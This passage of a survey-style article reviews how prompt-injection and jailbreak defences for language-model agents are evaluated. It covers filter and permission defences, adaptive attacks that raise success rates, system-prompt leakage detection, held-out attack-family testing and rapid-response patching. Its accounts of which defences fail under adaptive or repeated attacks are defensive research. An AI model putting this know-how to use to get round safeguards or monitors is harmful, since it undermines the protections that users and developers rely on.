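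| Defence | Open-Prompt-Injection | SEP | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 29% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 29% | 2% | 32% | 39% | 25% |
| PromptArmor | 31% | 69% | 5% | 6% | 1% | 37% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% |
| DataFilter | 7% | 1% | 0% | 8% | 3% | 27% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% |
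| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 6% |

DataSentinel stopped every attack when its designers evaluated it on Open-Prompt-Injection, but on AgentDyn 39% of attacks succeeded, compared with 40% with no defence. PISanitizer did well on five benchmarks but had no effect on WASP. SecAlign++, a specially trained model, had low attack success rates on every benchmark, but it completed only 19% of AgentDojo's tasks and 7% of AgentDyn's, compared with 52% and 56% for the undefended agent.

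Geng and colleagues used different language models for different benchmarks, so each figure is best compared with the top row of its own column. The WASP figures are less certain than the rest because they come from 84 cases, each cut down to a single web page, and another language model judged the results.

Geng and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, in which a small language model rewrites an injection according to whether the defence caught it or the target ignored it. Over 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions from documents, the average attack success rate rose from 4% under a standard attack to 86% for PISanitizer, from 22% to 79% for PIGuard, and from 7% to 21% for SecAlign++. Only Attention Tracker stayed near zero, but its utility was 15% even without an attack, compared with 74% with no defence.

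Most of these defences look for instructions, so they can miss documents that contain false information instead. Attacks that aimed to make the model repeat a false answer succeeded 81% of the time, both with no defence and with PIGuard. None of the other defences with reasonable utility reduced the success rate below 44%.

### A comparison based on 40 cases

He and colleagues reported similar results in June 2026. They tested seven published defences on AgentDojo, using the small model Qwen3-4B, and recorded the highest attack success rate against each defence over several attacks. These rates averaged 21.7% under static attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. PIGuard and two other defences had low rates under static attacks, but their rates reached up to 50.0% under adaptive ones.

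However, the static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. If those 40 were easier to attack, as the name suggests, some of the rise comes from the choice of cases. Running the static attacks on the same 40 would show how much. The sample is also small, so a rate of 50.0%, or 20 successes in 40, has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often, as in the other studies, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

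He and colleagues' own defence trains a model on varied generated attacks and has it check each action against the user's task. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against this defence, but other researchers haven't yet had much time to attack it.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A filter has to recognise every way of wording a malicious instruction, and no list covers them all. Several newer defences instead restrict the agent's actions, regardless of the wording. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email and the rules for that task don't allow payments, the agent can't make one, whatever the email contains.

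CaMeL, the strictest example, splits the work between two language models, as described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). A planning model writes a short program from the user's request, and the program sets which tools the agent will use and in what order. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't change the program. CaMeL also checks where each tool's inputs came from before letting the tool run. ROPE blocks a sensitive action if a key detail, such as the account to be paid, came from untrusted content rather than the user. Progent has a language model write rules about permitted tools and inputs, and ordinary code enforces them.

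In AutoDojo's tests, these three held up best. Their rates on AgentDojo stayed at or below 9% with every model, under both kinds of attack. The result for ROPE deserves some caution because four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE.

The defences reduce usefulness by very different amounts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's original results, in which it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's utility was 26.3% with GPT-4o-mini, against 66.7% for no defence, and 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini, against 77.2%. Weaker models probably have more trouble writing the program. Progent lowered utility on AgentDojo by 3.5 to 10.6 points, depending on the model, but on AgentDyn it reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed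 from 46.7% to 6.7%. An agent that rarely finishes anything also gives an attacker less to hijack, so some of the low attack rates are less impressive than they look. ROPE did much better on AgentDyn, with a utility of 43.3% and an AutoDojo rate of 2.9%.

Narisetty and colleagues ran their own adaptive test of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Utility under attack fell from 45% to 26%. This is weak evidence of robustness. The test used eight user tasks per simulation and a single hand-written adaptive attack, which did worse than the standard attack and so may have been poor. In one of the three simulations, no attack succeeded even without a defence. Excluding that simulation, the average success rates would be 38.7%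 without Progent, 6.4% with it and 4.0% for the adaptive attack. The researchers also work for a company that bases its products on this kind of defence.

*INFUSE* (2026) provides a counterexample. Its researchers tested simplified controls modelled on CaMeL and Progent with five language models, running the same 200 combinations of attack and task with and without the controls. Neither control reduced attacks by a statistically significant amount. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own versions, which only checked commands and left out most of CaMeL. The protection evidently comes from the whole design, so a developer who copies only the basic idea can't assume the same result.

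Even the full designs leave some attacks open. If the user asks an agent to pay whatever bill is in a file, the file has to influence the payment. Asking the user to confirm makes security depend again on a person, whom the attacker can fool and who may get tired of confirming. Limits on actions don't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, and CaMeL can leak information indirectly, as its designers showed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes how, when agents work together, one agent may pass on text from a database and the next agent's planning model may treat it as a trusted request.

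These defences replace a list of attacks with a list of permissions. Permissions are easier to list completely, because an agent has a limited number of tools, but a mistake in them leaves a gap that no test based on the wording of attacks will reveal.

### Checking the output in ordinary code

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler defence, a filter in ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the model's hidden instructions. They put three secrets in those instructions and had a second model try to extract them, with 10 attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. The filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Five other defences, four of which relied on the model to follow its security instructions, looked fairly strong for the first 25 rounds, but all five failed between rounds 39 and 277.

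The filter depends less on the attack list because the defender knows exactly which strings to look for, and an attacker's prompt can't change what the filter searches for. But its perfect score was almost inevitable, because Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret, the bot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the instructions, and the filter looks for the same kind of exact match. They acknowledge that a reply revealing a secret in altered form would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. They also don't report how many harmless replies the filter would block, and several of them work for a company that sells security testing. The experiment supports using such a filter to catch secrets repeated exactly, but not to protect information that can be leaked in other words.

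### Why adaptive scores are hard to compare

A fixed list at least gives everyone the same test. Adaptive attacks on PIGuard succeeded 71% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' study, 79% in PIArena, and between 0.8% and 28.0% in AutoDojo. Nasr and colleagues gave their attack access to the filter's confidence scores. PIArena fits the injection to each case and counts a success as soon as one version works, while AutoDojo requires one text to work for many requests. The agents also used different language models. Even AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against PIGuard 0.0% of the time in one study and 15% in another, perhaps partly because Ma and colleagues ran the filter on one sentence at a time.

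Changing the attack method can nearly double the success rate. Hofer and colleagues tried two automated attacks on Qwen3-4B. A search in which one language model rewrites the injection succeeded 45.2% of the time, while a gradient-based attack succeeded 24.1% of the time, even though it had full access to the model's weights. The choice of attacking model also affects the success rate, since a stronger model writes better injections but a heavily safety-trained one may refuse to help.

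It isn't clear whether people or programs are better at testing defences. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. But OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. The scenarios and rules differed, so these results don't contradict each other, but a defence could get very different scores depending on whether people or programs test it.

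Then there is the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate for one would imply 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. They evidently were not independent, probably because almost no attack worked in some scenarios. Testers therefore can't reliably calculate the rate for a hundred attempts from the rate for one, and have to measure it by making the attempts.

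AutoDojo's results were fairly stable when Ma and colleagues changed its settings. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, three attacking models had success rates between 24.9% and 28.0%, and increasing the rounds from two to 12 raised the rate from 26.0% to 30.8%. Telling the attacking model why each attempt had failed, and what score the filter gave it, lowered the rate to 23.4%. Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences may be chance. Comparing defences within one such benchmark seems reasonable, but comparing a rate from AutoDojo with one from another study is not.

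### What laboratories report

Developers describe how they tested each major model in a published system card. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, breaks down prompt-injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them, a risk that an average over both settings would have mostly hidden.

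Progress from one card to the next is harder to follow. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but bases this partly on a new benchmark. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate yet on an external benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. An outside test is useful here because the developer doesn't choose the attacks.

OpenAI's August update on GPT-5.6 gives separate figures for direct attacks, which come from the user, and indirect attacks, which are hidden in other material. In OpenAI's tests, the largest version, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by GPT-Red and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The 0.05% figure would be hard to interpret if OpenAI had also trained the model against GPT-Red, as with image defences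 tested on the attack used to train them. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, based on offline tests and attempts by internal and external testers.

An outside study suggests that lists of old jailbreaks are now a poor test of the leading models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most of the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that adapted over several tries. A test made only of fixed disguises would have missed nearly all of the confirmed jailbreaks.

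## Withholding whole families of jailbreaks from language-model defences

A fixed collection of jailbreaks makes a harder test if developers never see part of it. If testers split the collection at random, the training and test halves contain jailbreaks made by the same methods, and a defence can pass by recognising a familiar template. Leave-one-family-out testing avoids this by withholding everything made by one method:

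1. The testers choose one attack family and remove all its examples from the training and tuning data.
2. They train the defence on the other families and on harmless inputs.
3. They test it on the withheld family and on harmless inputs it hasn't seen.
4. They start again with an untrained copy and withhold a different family, until every family has had a turn.

Researchers call each round a fold. If $r_i$ is the share of attacks from family $i$ that the defence stops after training without that family, the testers should report every $r_i$, along with the mean and the worst fold:

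$$\bar r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}r_i,\qquad r_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i$$

An average score can hide a defence's failure on one held-out group of attacks, so it helps to report the lowest score too. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports both when comparing detectors. One detector, MirrorCheck, had an average AUC of 0.55 over five attacks on one model, but its scores on individual attacks ranged from 0.36, which is worse than guessing, to 0.92.

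### Two high scores from 2026

A system prompt is a developer's hidden instructions to a model, and some attackers try to make the model reveal them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector that examines a user's whole session. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and a small neural network classifies the resulting clusters by their pattern of links. Someone who keeps rewording the same request produces a large, tightly linked cluster.

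Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard in four folds, each withholding a different attack family. Each fold had about 2,000 test clusters, half of them attacks. AdvGuard caught every attack from three of the withheld families and 99.90% from the fourth, where it missed about one attack. Its mean recall (the share of attacks caught) was 99.98%, and it raised no false alarms.

AdvGuard did slightly worse in the main experiments than in the folds, catching 91% to 100% of attacks from the same four families. Withheld families should be harder to catch, so the folds were probably easier in some other way. The folds seem to have used ready-made clusters, whereas in the main experiments AdvGuard had to build its own from a stream where nine in ten queries were harmless.

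*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the protected model itself. A language model has many attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of a text. AttentionSwitch strengthens or weakens the output of a fifth of them, depending on the prompt. It was trained on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. In the main experiment, the harmful ones came from three families: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and prompts containing text optimised by a gradient-based search called GCG. The defended models rejected 96.58% of attacks on average. When trained on plain harmful requests alone, they rejected 96.44%.

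These averages cover five models and nine kinds of attack, but six of the nine use gradients to optimise text and arguably belong to one family. The main experiment trained on GCG, so five of its six "unseen" attacks worked much like a known one. Training on plain requests alone is a better test of withheld families. The table groups the results of that test by mechanism, averaged over the five models.

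| Kind of attack | Rejected with no defence | Rejected after training on plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (in training) | 90.4% | 99.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 57.2% | 94.4% |
| Text optimised with gradients (six attacks) | 74.1% | 96.7% |
| Requests reworded by a language model | 48.9% | 93.8% |
| All nine attacks | 71.2% | 96.4% |

The undefended models already rejected 71.2% of the attacks, so the defence stopped about 88% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. If each withheld mechanism counts equally, the average is 95.0%. The lowest result for any one model and attack was 84.7%.

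The two versions also differ widely in some individual results, despite their near-identical averages. On a DeepSeek model, the version trained on three families rejected 72.8% of the jailbreaks written by people, even though its training data included some. The version trained on plain requests, whose training data included none, rejected 93.2%. With so few training prompts, adding a family to the training data evidently doesn't guarantee better results against that family.

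### Generalisation or shared cues

A high score on a withheld family may mean that the defence has learned something common to all attacks. For example, AttentionSwitch might strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests, which would help no matter how an attacker disguises them. The score may instead reflect a narrower cue that the withheld family shares with the training data, or a cue that comes from how researchers collected the attacks and the harmless inputs.

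Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found signs that classifiers trained to detect malicious prompts may have relied on cues from how the data was collected. He combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity. In ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in both training and test, the AUC was 0.996, but it fell to 0.912 when he withheld one whole dataset at a time. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to classify a prompt correctly. Fomin doesn't claim that this caused the drop, because removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the AUC.

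He also tried withholding whole categories of attack. For plain harmful requests, the detection rate was 71.1% when he withheld one of the two datasets at a time and 44.6% when he withheld both. The two datasets resemble each other, so withholding only one left similar data in the training set. As in ASVspoof, a family with a new name may not be new to the defence. For jailbreaks, withholding both datasets made almost no difference (70.8% against 69.8%).

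Testers could check for this by measuring the distance from each withheld family to its nearest relative in the training data, much as Mintun and colleagues did for image corruptions. If detection falls steadily as the distance grows, the defence probably relies on similarity, but generalisation is the better explanation if detection stays high for distant families. The distance measure should reflect what the defence can observe. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort attacks on agents into 12 kinds by the traces they leave in system logs and tool descriptions, rather than by how they arrive. For testing, they use a standard list of security threats to group the 12 kinds into seven families, and withhold each family in turn.

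Tests should also withhold whole collections of harmless inputs. When Fomin withheld a collection of office emails from training, his classifier flagged 17.4% of them as malicious, compared with 0.8% in a test whose training data included emails from that collection. The two figures come from different samples, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. AdvGuard flagged no harmless queries in its four folds, but in a separate test it flagged 3.4% of harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Someone who repeatedly asks for changes to an essay also sends many similar queries, so a good test would include plenty of such users.

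Obidov and colleagues tested models on 250 harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to shoot a goal in football. After training on plain harmful requests, the models refused 10.3% of them, against 8.6% with no defence. That is good evidence that AttentionSwitch doesn't simply react to alarming words. For a defence trained on jailbreak templates, a harder control would put harmless requests into the same templates. If the defence refuses those too, it has probably learned the template.

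Adaptive testing can show whether an attacker can avoid the cue, whatever it is. Obidov and colleagues ran two of their attacks directly against the defended models, using the version trained on plain requests. The models rejected 85.2% of these attacks on average, compared with 94.7% when the researchers reused fixed examples of the same two attacks, so the attacks succeeded nearly three times as often. The defence still helped substantially, since undefended models rejected only 59.2%.

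Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard against two automated attacks that adjusted their queries in response to its refusals. The attacks recovered the exact system prompt at most 1% of the time, compared with 73% to 95% with no defence. However, neither attack was designed to avoid producing linked clusters. They acknowledge that an attacker might do so by paraphrasing or by spreading queries over several accounts, and their threat model excludes accounts working together. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues retested did badly against attacks designed for them, so AdvGuard's result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

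### False alarms and near-duplicates in deployment

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how detectors would behave in deployment. They ran four detectors that use a language model's internal activity on four models and 12 jailbreak families. Each detector gives a prompt $x$ a suspicion score $s(x)$ and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The tester sets the threshold using a set $C$ of harmless prompts and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$:

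$$\tau_\alpha=Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x):x\in C\}\big)$$

$Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score with a share $1-\alpha$ of the harmless prompts at or below it. With 200 prompts and a 5% limit, the threshold lies just below the ten highest scores.

A threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt may not suit another. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold for a detector called MTK to allow at most 5% false alarms on Dolly, a collection of tidy, purpose-written instructions. On prompts from real users, the false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Resetting the threshold using real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but it also showed that much of the detector's apparent success had come from flagging too many prompts. Average detection over the 12 families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3.

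MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, and the malicious ones come from collections of harmful requests, not from the 12 jailbreak families. In effect, the test withheld every family, much as Obidov and colleagues did by training on plain requests, and the results were far worse. With a stricter 1% limit on false alarms, none of the four internal detectors caught an average of more than 41.6% of attacks on any model, even though their average AUC was as high as 0.962. AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag too many harmless prompts to be usable.

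One of the 12 families, SAA, also shows how near-duplicates can distort a fold. Its 500 test prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in a string added to the end. At the 5% limit, MTK caught 0.2% of them on Llama-3 and 100% on Mistral. On Llama-2, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection from 11.4% to 100%, probably because near-copies get nearly the same score and so cross the threshold together. Counting the prompts as 500 separate cases makes the result look much more certain than it is.

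Tehabsim and colleagues therefore rebuilt the family with 850 different requests. Detection hardly changed, at 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 99.9% on Mistral, so the original results didn't depend on the single request. Without the added strings, MTK caught 96.9% of the same requests on Llama-3. The rebuilt family still uses one construction method, so it gives better evidence about SAA but not about other jailbreaks. All the attacks in the study were also fixed in advance.

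### Recovering after a few examples

If a defence can't stop every new family, its developers can try to repair it quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced RapidResponseBench to measure how well this works. Developers see one or a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies, update the defence, and then test it against two kinds of new attack. In-distribution attacks use the same version of a strategy for different harmful requests. Out-of-distribution attacks use a changed version, such as one that encodes the request differently, to imitate attackers who modify a jailbreak after it stops working.

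Peng and colleagues compared five ways of updating a defence, all of which start with a language model that writes up to 1,000 imitations of each observed jailbreak. The best method used the imitations to retrain a filter that checks prompts before the main model answers. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, it cut the average attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on in-distribution attacks and more than 15 on out-of-distribution ones. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was about 12% without the imitations and 1.3% with them. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well on in-distribution attacks but lost much more of its advantage on the changed, out-of-distribution versions.

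The factor of 15 doesn't measure robustness to a withheld family, because the developers have already seen the original version of every strategy. The out-of-distribution attacks are closer to ASVspoof's varied attacks than to its wholly unknown ones. The false-alarm results may be optimistic too. Retraining the filter barely increased refusals of harmless WildChat queries, but the training data also included WildChat queries, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably explains part of the result.

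A later experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues suggests that giving a defence examples of a new attack can weaken it against others. They replaced 200 of MTK's stored malicious prompts with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell both for SAA, from 43.8% to 32.4%, and for the other families, from 47.2% to 9.5%. MTK works differently from a retrained filter, so this doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' findings. But Peng and colleagues gave their defences examples of all six strategies at once, and their main results don't show what happens to detection of attacks without examples. Developers who repair a defence should retest it on those attacks too.

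RapidResponseBench also assumes that somebody notices the new jailbreak. Peng and colleagues suppose that developers can identify harmful answers after the model has sent them, and the test begins once the examples are in hand. In practice, the delay may matter more than the quality of the repair. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds $r$ times a day, developers take $d$ days to notice and repair it, and the repair cuts its success by a factor of $k$. Over $T$ days, the number of successes is

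$$N=rd+\frac{r(T-d)}{k}$$

If jailbreaks succeed 100 times a day before a repair, a repair after one day limits the 30-day total to about 112 successes when $k$ is 240 and 293 when $k$ is 15. A repair after ten days limits it to about 1,008 and 1,133, respectively. The weaker repair after one day therefore allows far fewer successes than the stronger one after ten days.

The formula counts every success as equally harmful and doesn't account for attackers switching to another jailbreak. Peng and colleagues say rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs long access to a jailbroken model. They warn that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer could cause serious harm.
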